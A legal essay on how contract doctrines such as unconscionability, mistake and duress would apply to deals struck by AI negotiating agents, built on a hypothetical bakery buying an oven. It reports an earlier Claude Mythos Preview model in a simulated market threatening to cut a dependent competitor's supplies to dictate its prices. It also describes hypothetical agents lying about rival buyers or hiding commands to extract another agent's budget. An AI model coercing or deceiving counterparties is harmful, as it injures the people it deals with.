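The dealer could compare the two agents to lawyers. A client whose lawyer is less skilled than the other side's still has to honour the deal, and must take any complaint to the lawyer. Gleeson counted it against Mr and Mrs Roberts that they had legal advice, without considering whether the landlords had better advice. If courts compared the advisers, most settlements would be open to challenge.

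Harsimar Dhanoa, whose work Cheong and Zou discuss, similarly compares the relationship between a trader and the programmer of its trading software to that between a client and a lawyer. Dhanoa thinks a court should therefore focus on what the trader knew, especially when the trader chose a commonly available tool.

Lawyers, however, must qualify before they can practise, and clients can sue them for negligence, while the makers of early agentic devices disclaimed responsibility in their terms of service. A lawyer normally takes an offer back to the client for a decision, but a negotiating agent can accept it without telling anyone. An agent can also be far worse than any licensed lawyer.

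These are good reasons to set standards for negotiating agents or to make their developers pay for failures. They are weaker reasons to take the bargain away from the dealer, who neither built nor chose the bakery's agent. The comparison fails if an agent is so poor that its user effectively had no help, because that user is in the same position as someone who negotiated alone. The list in Blomley includes "lack of assistance", but only where assistance was necessary, so the user would still have to show why they could not have managed without it.

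### A weakness the user chose

The bakery's choice of a cheap agent does not automatically defeat its claim. In Blomley, one party was too drunk to negotiate intelligently and the other knew it. Drunkenness can be a special disadvantage even though people usually choose to drink, because the claim depends on the person's condition when they made the deal and what the other side did about it.

Buying a cheap agent is a more deliberate choice, though. The user pays less and accepts a greater risk of poor deals. If courts undid those deals, other traders would in effect be insuring these users for free, and might respond by avoiding them. Stone (2024), in *The Inequality of Bargaining Power Principle*, raises the same concern about rules that protect poor parties, which may make businesses less willing to contract with them.

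This reasoning assumes that users know what they are choosing. The people in Project Deal gave little sign of noticing which model they had, and the bakery's owner could not have known what the dealer would use. The Amadios' ignorance helped their case because it changed their decision. Mason thought that no rational person who knew the state of Vincenzo's company would have signed. The bakery's owner could likewise say that, if warned about the dealer's agent, they would have asked for a second quote or negotiated in person, which is believable for a $10,000 purchase. But the owner could have found the overcharge by looking up the oven's price, while the Amadios had no access to the bank's records.

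Some users have no real choice of agent. They may be able to afford only a free one, or developers may sell their best models only to large companies. These users can't fairly be blamed for having a weak agent, but they still have to meet Gleeson's objection. Mr and Mrs Roberts had not chosen to be without a right to renew their lease, and they lost. Being unable to get a better agent is only a lack of bargaining power unless it also leaves the user unable to judge the deal.

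A poor user with a bad agent may do better to rely on poverty and lack of education, which all the older cases recognise. In Cresswell v Potter, an English judge read "poor and ignorant" generously to cover "a member of the lower income group" who was "less highly educated". The agent's failings would then help explain how the user's poverty led to a bad deal.

### Opaque systems and the people who face them

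Cheong and Zou suggest that a business may create "a special form of cognitive and informational disadvantage" for its customers by choosing an AI system that is unpredictable and hard to understand. Even the developers of some AI models can't follow the reasoning behind a particular decision. The business that deploys such a model has often bought it from someone else and can't inspect its code or training data. Customers see only a screen, and rarely learn that an unpredictable system set their terms.

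Cheong and Zou give the example of a travel insurer whose model sets prices using weather reports, travel advisories and social media posts. The model changes as new data arrive, can quote different prices for identical inputs, and leaves no usable record of how it set each price. A customer can't tell whether a high quote reflects a real risk or an error. Everyone who buys from the insurer shares this disadvantage, whatever their age or education, so courts would have to consider a whole class of customers instead of one person's circumstances. Cheong and Zou accept that such a disadvantage may not come from the kind of personal infirmity that Singapore law requires.

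Opacity alone seems a weak ground. Shoppers seldom know how a shop set its prices, and a human salesperson's reasoning is hidden too. To judge a price of $13,500, the bakery needed to know what other dealers charged, and it could have found that out without understanding the dealer's model. Opacity is more serious when the system keeps making decisions after the contract begins. If an algorithm could reset the monthly charge for the service plan, the bakery could not work out in advance what the plan would cost.

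The argument becomes weaker still when both sides use AI, because Cheong and Zou mainly have businesses and their customers in mind. The bakery and the dealer may be equally unable to explain why one agent made the offer and the other accepted it, and Deane's test concerns inequality between the parties. The dealer also isn't responsible for the opacity of the bakery's agent. And an agent can collect quotes from ten insurers, or repeat a request with small changes to see what affects the price, which a busy insurance customer won't do.

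The dealer could still know more than the bakery about how the bakery's agent behaves. A dealer whose agent has handled thousands of sales can study the logs, and might learn that a particular cheap model always gives in after the third refusal. The bakery buys an oven perhaps once in ten years and has no idea how its agent behaves under pressure. If the dealer used what it learned to set its offers, the bakery could point to a specific weakness that the dealer had found and exploited. That would be a much better case than showing only that one model was stronger.

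### Which inequalities should matter

Stone argues that whether the law should protect the user with the weaker agent depends on what contract law is for. Stone defines bargaining power as a party's ability to make a deal serve its own objectives. Much of that power comes from what each side believes will happen if they don't agree. If the same oven was available elsewhere for $10,000, a buyer who knew this had no reason to pay $13,500, however persuasive the dealer's agent was. The bakery's agent was weak partly because it lacked this information or didn't use it.

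Some economists think contract law should aim only to make people better off overall. On that view, ignorance of other sellers' prices is not obviously a problem if buyers pay no more than the goods are worth to them. The bakery valued the oven at $14,000, so a price of $13,500 is acceptable. On the strictest version of the view, even $14,500 is acceptable, because the bakery loses $500 and the dealer gains more than that.

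Economists have more reason to worry about what people do to avoid such deals. If both sides pay for better agents and the improvements cancel out, they have spent money without adding anything to the $6,000 they were dividing. Equal power can also cause problems because, as Stone notes, evenly matched parties have more reason to bluff and so may take longer to agree or fail to agree at all.

Under another group of theories, associated with Locke and Kant, a contract is valid if both sides made it freely. Threats, fraud and manipulation invalidate it, but one side's stronger position does not. Gleeson's reasoning in Berbatis is close to this. On this view, any price that unequal agents reached by honest haggling would be acceptable, but a deal reached by tricking the bakery's agent into revealing its limit might not be.

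The bakery does best under theories that measure fairness by the price in a competitive market, such as those of Peter Benson and of James Gordley and Hao Jiang. Under these theories, a deal is suspect if need or ignorance kept one party from using the market and so let the other charge more than the market price. Stone suggests that the law should then presume that the weaker party can set the deal aside, and let the other side rebut this with evidence of "impeccable procedure". The dealer would have to justify the extra $3,500, and it would not be enough to point out that the bakery still gained $500.

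Stone's own view goes further, holding that a contract should reflect a plausible idea, shared by both parties, of what they owe each other, including what they owe because of injustice in the wider society. In ordinary cases each side may pursue its own interests, provided the price benefits both roughly equally. If that means an equal split of the surplus, the oven should have cost about $11,000. A bakery owner who could not afford a better agent because of an unfair distribution of wealth would also have a stronger complaint than one who chose a weak agent to save money.

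Stone doubts that courts can investigate such things case by case, and would leave much of the task to legislatures, which can set general rules such as a minimum wage. The party who needs protection in a particular deal is also not always the poorer one. Stone discusses Alaska Packers Association v. Domenico, an American case from 1902 in which fishermen went on strike when their employer badly needed them and won a promise of higher pay, which a court refused to enforce. If their original wages were unjust, the court may have protected the wrong side. A rule that always favoured the user with the weaker agent could make the same mistake when a large company uses a cheap purchasing agent and a small supplier has paid for a good one.

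## Whose knowledge and intention count when software negotiates

Suppose the bakery persuades a court in Sydney or London that relying on an incompetent agent put it at a special disadvantage. It must still show that the dealer exploited that disadvantage, and it is hard to exploit a weakness without knowing about it. The dealer's owner was asleep when the two agents agreed on $13,500. Nobody at the dealership had read any messages from the bakery's agent or knew which model it ran on.

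A human salesman would have noticed that the buyer was struggling, and the law usually treats what an employee learns on the job as the employer's knowledge. If software is only a tool, as DeMott argues, it has no knowledge to attribute to the business using it. A dealer that replaces its sales staff with software might therefore save on wages and also avoid being treated as knowing many facts that could be used against it.

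### What the stronger side must know

In Amadio, Justice Mason set a fairly relaxed standard of knowledge. He thought it unconscionable to take unfair advantage of another party's disadvantage, whether one knows of the disadvantage or only knows facts that would "raise that possibility in the mind of any reasonable person". The second case reads like constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonable person in the party's position ought to have known.

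Harry Kakavas relied on this passage before the High Court of Australia in *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013). He had lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's casino between June 2005 and August 2006. Crown had courted him with rebates on his losses and trips on its corporate jet, and it knew he had been treated for a gambling problem. Before his return, he had supplied a report from a psychologist who wrote that she could not assess whether Crown should readmit him.

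Kakavas lost the case. The judges held that he had no special disadvantage, because he could choose to stay away from the casino and had done so for months at a time. They also held that Crown did not know enough. They explained that constructive notice comes from disputes over competing claims to property, in which a buyer has to investigate, and that courts have long refused to extend it to ordinary commerce. They read Mason as meaning only wilful ignorance, which is shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as the Amadios' bank manager had done.

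The judges wrote that a court will take away the benefit of a bargain for unconscionability only on "proof of a predatory state of mind". Indifference to the other side's interests is not enough.

This comes close to giving immunity to a dealer with an automated sales agent. A dealer who never looks at the negotiations is at worst indifferent, and becomes wilfully ignorant only if something obvious has already come to a person's attention. Dealers who would rather not know therefore have a reason not to read the logs.

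The ruling may not reach that far. The judges stressed that gamblers and casinos openly set out to inflict losses on each other, on the basis that "no quarter is asked and none is given". An oven sale can benefit both sides, although the dealer could reply that haggling over how to divide the benefit is just as adversarial. The status of the "predatory" requirement, which Bigwood and colleagues criticise, is also uncertain. Cheong and Zou observe that the High Court has neither endorsed nor explained the requirement in later decisions.

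### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Crown had staff who met Kakavas, but in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) programs on both sides made the contract, and five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts in that situation.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making trades, which ensure that there is always someone to deal with. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing new orders, and the number of offers on the exchange gradually fell.

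B2C2, an English firm, traded there using software designed by Maxime Boonen, one of its directors. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be no offers, so he added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017 the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

As the real offers ran out, B2C2's software began offering ether at the fallback price. Two other customers had borrowed ether. The exchange's system valued their debts at the prices then listed, treated the customers as unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. It made 13 such purchases on 19 April. B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

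Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a basic error by one side. In Singapore, a contract made under such an error is void if the other side actually knew of it, and voidable if the other side only ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably. Unilateral mistake is a different doctrine from special disadvantage, but both require a court to identify a person whose knowledge it can examine.

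Four of the five judges upheld the trades. They held that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the surrounding circumstances and not about the terms of the contracts. The judges cited a Victorian case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old. A seller who notices an error of that kind may generally keep quiet.

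The majority also considered who would have known about a relevant mistake if there had been one. B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and it could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had written it to do. The judges therefore looked at what Boonen knew from the time he wrote the code until the programs made the contracts. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that.

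Knowing the type of mistake would have been enough, even if Boonen had not foreseen the exact failure. It would also have counted against him if he had discovered the problem later and let the program run to profit from it. But the trial judge found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price, and had never considered customers with borrowed funds. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to have known of the mistake.

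Quoine had asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the trades. The majority refused because both sides had chosen a way of trading in which neither could review a trade before it went through.

### Keeping an obvious windfall

At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought it came too late to show what he knew when the programs made the contracts. Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He considered the email the key document in the case. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening, and Boonen's email showed the answer.

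Mance argued that hardly anyone could satisfy the majority's test. A programmer would have to foresee the particular trades, which is impossible, or believe that any trade at that price would be a mistake. Either way, the court ignores market conditions on the day of the trades, which it would normally treat as central.

The majority worried about judges reviewing whether a contract was reasonable after the programs had made it. Mance's rule would apply only if there was a fundamental error that anyone would recognise at once, and if reversing the contract would harm neither the other side nor outsiders. He would have made the contracts voidable instead of void, because B2C2's program could have resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer before anyone woke up. He did not think Quoine's carelessness decided the matter, since a mouse eating a cable could have caused the same failure.

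He added that keeping the money could itself be unconscionable, because B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as it learned of the trades. He compared this with an English case he had decided, in which a man bought a car and insisted on keeping the valuable number plate that the seller had left on it by mistake.

Australian lawyers disagree about whether keeping the benefit of a deal can be unconscionable. Justice Deane wrote in Amadio of a stronger party's attempt to "enforce, or retain the benefit of" a deal, and Cheong and Zou cite two senior judges who have since suggested that keeping a benefit can be enough. Bigwood and Pauline Ridge object that the wrong is exploiting a person's impaired consent, which happens when the parties make the deal.

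The dispute matters more for automated deals because people may not learn of them until after they are made. A price of $13,500 isn't an obvious windfall, so a dealer who sees only that figure will think the agent made a good sale. But if the dealer reads in the log that the agent got the bakery's $14,000 limit by hiding a command in its messages, and keeps the money anyway, the bakery could argue that keeping it is unconscionable. The bakery would have a better chance if it complained before delivery than after six months of use.

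### Tactics that nobody wrote

Simon Thorley, the trial judge in Quoine, reasoned that the relevant knowledge belongs to whoever caused a machine to work as it did. For a kitchen blender, that is the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, but for trading software it is the programmer. He expected the law to develop further once a computer could "be said to have a mind of its own".

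This method is hard to apply to a language model, even if the model has no mind. Developers usually run these models with some randomness in their word choice, so the same offer can get different replies. Removing the randomness would make the replies more repeatable but would not solve the problem. Boonen was a useful witness because he had written the fallback rule and could explain it, but nobody writes a rule telling the dealer's agent to claim that another buyer is waiting. If the agent makes that claim, the tactic comes from patterns the model learned in training, and the engineers who trained it knew nothing about the bakery.

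A court looking for the programmer would find several candidates. The model's developer may know in general how the model tends to bargain, but isn't a party to the contract. A software company may have turned the model into a sales agent. Someone at the dealership may have told the agent to get the best price and never go below $8,000. All of them could truthfully say they had not planned the tactic.

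The Singapore Court of Appeal quoted Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik's comment on Thorley's decision. They warned that if a court considers only what people knew at the moment of contract, anyone who uses an algorithm escapes the rules on mistake completely, "which cannot be correct". The majority avoided that result by looking back at what the programmer knew. With a language model, a court that looks back may find nobody who knew anything relevant.

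Part of the majority's approach still works, because they also counted what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract. B2C2's trades were over before anyone noticed, but a sales agent may work for months, and the dealer enters each new contract knowing what it learned from earlier sales. For language models, a court may therefore learn more by asking what the operator found out while running the agent than what anyone intended when building it.

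### Responsibility without a guilty programmer

Mik places the risk on operators, the people or companies who "initiate and control the program and benefit from its operations". According to Cheong and Zou, Mik argues that an operator who chooses an opaque tool must accept the risks of using it. Vincent Ooi takes a similar view of software failures, but makes an exception where it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

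Mik's rule would stop the dealer from excusing a lie by saying that it had no idea what its agent would write. But the bakery is also an operator that chose an opaque tool, so on the same principle it bears the risk that the tool bargains badly. The rule therefore helps the bakery if the dealer's agent deceived it, but not if the agent only bargained better.

Cheong and Zou would rely on a broader kind of constructive knowledge than Mason described. They would ask whether a business ought to have known that its system was likely to impair the ability of a whole class of users to protect themselves. The business wouldn't need to know anything about the particular customer. To decide what a reasonable business would have foreseen, a court could look at current standards for managing AI risks. Financial regulation already offers a model, since European Union law requires firms that trade by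 algorithm to have controls against erroneous orders and to test and monitor their systems. If a business could foresee harm and provided no explanation, human oversight or way to opt out, a court might treat that failure as exploitation.

In Australia, this proposal conflicts with Kakavas, which rejected constructive notice and held that indifference was not enough. Judges would probably need a statute to adopt it. The proposal also leaves open what counts as exploiting a known weakness. Gilbert + Tobin cite research in which buyer agents routinely revealed their users' private budget limits despite instructions not to. A dealer whose agent asks every buyer for its limit can therefore expect some to answer, but human salespeople also routinely ask customers about their budgets, and that is not considered exploitation. Using a hidden command to make the other agent reveal its limit is much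 more likely to count.

Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system. This general rule does not depend on anyone's state of mind, but there is an exception for unexpected actions. According to Gilbert + Tobin, users are not responsible for an action if they could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or reasonably ought to have known, that they would not expect it.

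The exception suits cases like the one in which an American got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car. The dealer could not have expected the sale, and the buyer must have known that. The bakery would struggle to use the exception to challenge the price, because it had authorised its agent to spend $14,000. It might have a better chance of challenging the exit fee if it had never imagined that its agent could agree to one, but it would still have to show that the other party ought to have realised this. Gilbert + Tobin also warn that with AI "the unexpected is to be expected". If courts took that literally, no user could rely on the exception.

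Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School propose objective standards in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They assume that today's AI programs have no intentions, so any rule that depends on intention could let the people behind the programs escape liability. They would have the law presume that those people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, or hold them to a standard such as reasonable care.

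Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the idea also applies to bargaining. If the dealer's agent invents a rival buyer, a court could ask whether the dealer took reasonable care to prevent false statements, without asking whether anyone meant to lie. A dealer that had tested its agent and added safeguards against such claims might escape liability for a rare failure, and the bakery would bear the loss. A stricter standard would make the dealer pay despite those precautions.

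### The college that dropped its checks

Australia already has a statute under which a court can find a business's methods unconscionable without finding that any individual intended the harm. Section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is "in all the circumstances, unconscionable". Parliament stated that judge-made doctrine does not limit the section, and that it can apply to a system of conduct even if nobody identifies a particular victim. The section also covers conduct after the parties make a contract. According to JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight*, the Full Federal Court has accepted that a claimant doesn't need a special disadvantage, but the High Court has not yet settled the point.

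The main decision on systems is the High Court of Australia's *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which lawyers usually call Productivity Partners after the appeal heard with it. Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered vocational courses. The government paid the fees directly to the college, and each student then owed the government the fees plus 20%. The debt arose just after a fixed date in each unit of study. The college had two checks that reduced the known risks that recruiters would mislead people and that unwitting or unsuitable students would still be enrolled on that date.

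In September 2015 the college removed both checks. Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice* reports that recruiters had complained that the checks cost them money. The college's profits rose from A$326,000 to A$18.9 million, while students, many from disadvantaged backgrounds, owed large sums for courses they never started.

The college argued that the regulator had to show that the college intended these risks to materialise, including the recruiters' misconduct. The High Court rejected this argument, as AICD's *High Court confirms officers' liability in corporate wrongdoing* reports, and all seven judges found the conduct unconscionable. Justices Gordon and Edelman also set out how a court can determine what a company intends. Gordon drew on Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", which holds that companies reveal their intentions through the systems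 they adopt. The college knew that its checks reduced the exploitation of students and removed them to make more money, so Gordon inferred that it intended the result. It made no difference whether any individual at the college had chosen misconduct as a way to raise profits.

The Nightly's *'Game-changer' ruling to target dodgy business tactics* reports that Bant has said the decision could extend to harms that occur through AI. The theory suits language models because it does not depend on identifying who devised a tactic. A regulator can prove a system by showing a pattern in its results or by producing direct evidence of how it works. For a negotiating agent, the pattern would be in the record of its deals, and the direct evidence would include its instructions, training goals and any limits on what it may say.

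Cheong and Zou say that section 21(4)(b), the provision on systems, does not require knowledge. Productivity Partners only weakly supports that claim. The college had the checks because it knew about the risks, and the judges relied on that knowledge. Bant herself, writing with Jeannie Paterson, finds that a defendant's state of mind still plays a key role in decisions under the statute.

### An agent tuned for profit

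Suppose the dealer has its agent trained on past negotiations, with a reward for profit on each sale. Three months later, a manager reads in a report that buyers with strong agents accept the exit fee 5% of the time, while those with cheap agents accept it 90% of the time. The logs show that the dealer's agent now calls the fee a "standard administrative term", and that the cheap agents don't work out what it would cost. The manager is pleased and changes nothing. The bakery buys its oven the following week.

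Training the agent to make a profit was not exploitation. Businesses pay sales staff commission for the same reason. On the first day, the dealer was in much the same position as Boonen, with a commercial motive and no plan to profit from anyone's confusion. But after the report, in the Quoine majority's terms, the person running the algorithm knew of a type of mistake and kept the program going to take advantage of it.

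The dealer's best defence under Kakavas is that the manager had never heard of the bakery. The disadvantage must be "sufficiently evident" to the stronger party, and the manager knew only that many buyers had poor agents. The bakery could reply that someone who sets out to exploit buyers with poor agents doesn't need to know who those buyers will be. Kakavas himself was one of Crown's largest Australian players, so the judges did not have to decide whether knowledge about a type of customer is enough. A court that accepted the bakery's reply would still have to find a special disadvantage behind the agent's failure.

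Section 21 fits better. The report is evidence of the pattern, and the training goal and the manager's decision are evidence of how the system works. The manager might also be personally liable. In Productivity Partners, the High Court held an executive liable because he knew the essential facts and took part in the conduct.

But the college had removed safeguards, while this dealer never had any. When a company removes a safeguard, a court can compare results before and after, and there is usually a record of the reasons. Cheong and Zou would treat a company the same way if it recognised a risk and failed to add a safeguard, but that was not the conduct before the High Court. The dealer's position would be much closer to the college's if its agent had originally stated the full cost of leaving the plan and the manager had deleted that message because sales fell. Even then, the dealer could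 point out that the bakery received a working oven, whereas many students got nothing for their debts.

A report that showed only higher prices would be much less damaging. Suppose buyers with cheap agents pay 12% more on average, and the logs show only ordinary haggling. A manager who reads this learns that the dealer has a good negotiator. Continuing to use it is hard bargaining, even if the manager fully understands the capability gap.

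The dealer might also decide not to commission reports. Under Kakavas, that would probably leave it better off than a careful competitor that checks its agent's conduct and finds a problem. Section 21 reduces this advantage because a regulator can reconstruct the pattern from the deals and treat the lack of monitoring as part of the system. The regulator would still have to address the fact that the college's risks were known. A dealer could plausibly plead ignorance in its first year of using such an agent, but that excuse would become less convincing once customers started complaining about the same fee.

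## Duress and undue influence in deals between AI agents

To prove duress, the bakery needs to show that the dealer made an illegitimate threat and left the bakery no reasonable alternative but to agree. It doesn't need to show that it was under a special disadvantage, or that the dealer knew which model it was using.

Suppose the bakery has paid the $13,500 and scrapped its old oven. Two days before delivery, the dealer's agent writes that it will release the new oven only if the bakery pays another $2,000. The bakery's agent pays within seconds, using a separate budget for installation.

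### How duress works

On duress, American courts often follow sections 175 and 176 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's 1981 summary of contract law. Farnsworth (1982), in *Coercion in Contract Law*, divides the rule into four requirements. There must be a threat, it must be improper, it must induce the victim to agree, and it must be serious enough to justify giving in.

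The dealer's polite offer to deliver the oven for another $2,000 is also a threat to withhold it, because the dealer already owes the bakery that oven. If the two sides had no contract yet, the same message would only be a quote.

Section 176 has two lists of threats that the law condemns, which it calls improper. Threats on the first list are improper even if the resulting deal is fair:

- a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as damaging someone's property)
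- a threat of criminal prosecution
- a threat to bring a lawsuit in bad faith
- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim

The second list applies only if the resulting deal is unfair. It covers threats of acts that would hurt the victim without much benefiting the person making the threat, threats that work because of earlier unfair dealing, and other uses of power for illegitimate ends. A threat can therefore be improper even when the threatened act is lawful. Varsity Tutors, a bar exam study guide, gives the example of threatening a lawsuit to win a concession on an unrelated matter.

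The dealer's demand probably belongs in the last category on the first list, unless the dealer had a good reason for it. If the manufacturer had doubled its prices and the dealer could not afford to deliver at $13,500, saying so would give the bakery a useful choice. The Harvard law professor Elhauge would ask whether the dealer would have kept the oven even if the threat could not have won it more money. If so, the message is a warning and the law should allow it. If the dealer would otherwise have delivered, the threat is contrived, which Elhauge considers coercive.

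The test for inducement is whether the threat led the actual victim to agree. It doesn't matter that the victim was unusually timid, as Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Duress by Threat* (2016) explains. The dealer therefore can't defend itself by saying that a better agent would have ignored the message. But the bakery must also have had no reasonable alternative, and a victim's timidity counts for less on that question. The same textbook says that a supplier who holds up a shipment to get a higher price does not commit duress if the buyer could get identical goods elsewhere.

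### Gears for the Navy

The best-known American case on withheld goods is *Austin Instrument v Loral Corp* (Chief Judge Fuld, 1971). Loral had a $6 million Navy contract for radar sets and hired Austin, a much smaller company, to supply 23 of the roughly 40 gear parts it needed. When Loral won a second Navy contract in 1966, it offered Austin only the parts on which Austin had made the lowest bid. Austin insisted on supplying all 40. It also demanded higher prices under the first contract, even for parts it had already delivered, and then stopped deliveries.

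Loral asked all ten gear manufacturers on its approved list for help. The best offer was to start delivering in October, too late for the radar sets due in September. Loral gave in and told Austin in writing that it had "no choice or alternative". After the last delivery in July 1967, it asked for its money back.

New York's highest court ruled for Loral by four votes to three. Fuld wrote that a threat to break a contract is wrongful but does not by itself amount to duress. The buyer must also show that it could not get the goods elsewhere and that an ordinary lawsuit for breach would not be an adequate remedy. Loral faced penalties for late delivery, possible cancellation, and harm to its relationship with its most important kind of customer. Damages won from Austin a year or two later would not have helped Loral deliver the radar sets due in September.

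A victim of duress must normally complain promptly. Loral had waited about a year, but Fuld accepted its explanation that Austin might have stopped deliveries again if it had complained sooner. The dissenting judges thought the trial court's decision on whether Loral had other options should have been final. Loral had contacted only the suppliers it knew, although a trade registry listed many more.

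Austin's power over Loral, a larger company, came from having the parts when nobody else could supply them, not from size or wealth. Duress does not require a more capable AI agent either. A user with the cheapest negotiating agent on the market can coerce a user with a frontier model if the first has something the second urgently needs.

### The withheld oven

The result for the bakery depends largely on how soon it could get another oven. Suppose it loses $600 for each day it can't bake. If another dealer could deliver tomorrow, the bakery would lose $600, which it could add to its claim against the first dealer. If the wait is five weeks, refusing to pay the $2,000 would lose it $21,000 and perhaps its regular customers. Giving in is then the sensible choice, and the bakery has a strong claim of duress.

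The bakery has also paid in advance, so it would need $10,000 more to buy another oven while the dealer still had its $13,500. A small business may not have that money, and if the bakery doesn't, a judge could hardly call buying another oven a reasonable alternative.

Negotiating agents could make this part of the test harder to satisfy. In 1966, contacting ten manufacturers took effort, and Fuld thought it unreasonable to expect Loral to try companies it didn't know. The bakery's agent could send a request to every dealer in the country in a minute. The dissenting judges' point about the trade registry would therefore be much stronger today, although a quick reply from an unknown company doesn't prove that its oven works. If another oven was available and the bakery's agent paid without looking for one, the bakery would probably lose, because the alternative existed even though the agent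 didn't find it.

The bakery should complain as soon as it has the oven and knows what happened, because silence could ratify the new price. It may also have a simpler argument than duress. According to the official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, a change to a contract is ineffective if one side extorted it without a legitimate commercial reason.

### Lawful pressure

Many effective threats don't involve breaking a contract. English law treats these threats cautiously, as in the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was a small travel agency that sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, and the airline was the only one operating them. Several agencies claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012, the airline used its rights under the contract to cut Times Travel's fortnightly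 allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and give notice that it would end their arrangement.

Times Travel signed a new agreement that gave up its claims to past commission, because it would otherwise have gone out of business. One of its directors had seen a draft a few days earlier, but the airline had refused to let him take a copy away to get legal advice.

Duress in English law requires an illegitimate threat or illegitimate pressure that caused the victim to agree. For economic duress, the victim must also have had no reasonable alternative. Times Travel lost because all five judges held that the airline's pressure was legitimate, although nobody disputed that the pressure had caused the agreement or that Times Travel had no alternative.

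Lord Hodge, writing for four of the justices, accepted that threatening a lawful act can be duress, as it can be blackmail. English courts had recognised this where a person exploits knowledge of a crime committed by the victim or someone close to them. They had also recognised it where a person facing a legal claim uses "reprehensible means" to make the claimant vulnerable and then forces them to give up the claim. The airline's conduct was not reprehensible in that sense. Lord Hodge added that courts will rarely find this kind of duress in commercial negotiation, because English law has no general rule against unequal bargaining power and no general duty to bargain in good faith.

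Lord Burrows agreed with the result but proposed a different test. He would treat the pressure as illegitimate if the stronger party had deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and did not genuinely believe in its own position. The airline genuinely believed it did not owe the commission, so Times Travel would have lost under his test too.

Suppose instead that the dealer is the only company that can repair the bakery's model of oven, and the bakery claims a $3,000 refund for past servicing. The dealer's agent gives proper notice that the service plan will end, and offers a new one only if the bakery drops its claim. The bakery has no alternative, just as in the case of the withheld oven, but an English court would probably uphold the deal. An American judge could consider the second list in section 176, particularly if the dealer had used earlier unfair dealing to make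 the bakery dependent on it.

Lord Burrows's test would be awkward to apply to an automated dealer, since a court would need to identify someone at the company and decide whether that person believed the refund was due. The majority did not make duress depend on such a belief, although they thought the airline's good faith supported their conclusion. Neither approach would help a bakery that agreed to pay $13,500 because the dealer's agent threatened to sell the oven to someone else, since a seller with no contract may refuse to sell.

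### Whether an agent can be coerced

A threat can change what a language model does. If the dealer's agent warns that it will report the bakery's agent to its developer and have it shut down, the bakery's agent might give in. But the shutdown would not normally hurt the bakery, so the bakery could well let its agent be reported instead of paying.

An agent may respond to the withheld oven by comparing the cost of delay with the $2,000 and paying without any sign of distress. The bakery still paid under duress if it had no reasonable alternative. Loral's managers also weighed their options, and their care in checking other suppliers helped their case.

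Older definitions of duress put more weight on the victim's state of mind. Fuld also wrote of a threat that prevents "the exercise of his free will", which sounds like a test of state of mind, but in deciding the case he looked at delivery dates, penalties and other suppliers. A court can look at the same kinds of facts in the bakery's case without deciding whether software has a will.

The dealer's agent might demand an answer within thirty seconds, leaving the bakery's agent no time to consult anyone. The short deadline would not create duress if the bakery could have refused and bought elsewhere the next morning, though it would help explain why the bakery's agent didn't look for other ovens. A user can prevent this problem by telling its agent never to accept an increase in an agreed price without approval.

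### Threats in simulated markets

Researchers have seen AI agents make threats of this kind, although the evidence comes from simulations, much of it from a test by the company Andon Labs. In the test, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

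Anthropic reported the clearest case in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing. An earlier version of the model persuaded a competitor to buy stock from it wholesale. Once the competitor depended on those supplies, the model threatened to cut them off to dictate the competitor's prices. The older Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did nothing comparable in the same test. Andon Labs, which ran the test, did not test the final version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic expected to behave somewhat better.

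The legal answer would depend on what the supplier had promised. If it had agreed to deliver for six months, its threat would resemble Austin's. If it could stop at any time, the threat would be closer to the Pakistani airline's, even though the supplier had deliberately created the dependence. Kiener (2026) mentions a form of pressure in which someone manipulates supply to leave another party with no viable economic alternative, but after Times Travel that alone would rarely be enough for duress in England. A real competitor would have a better argument anyway, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on prices.

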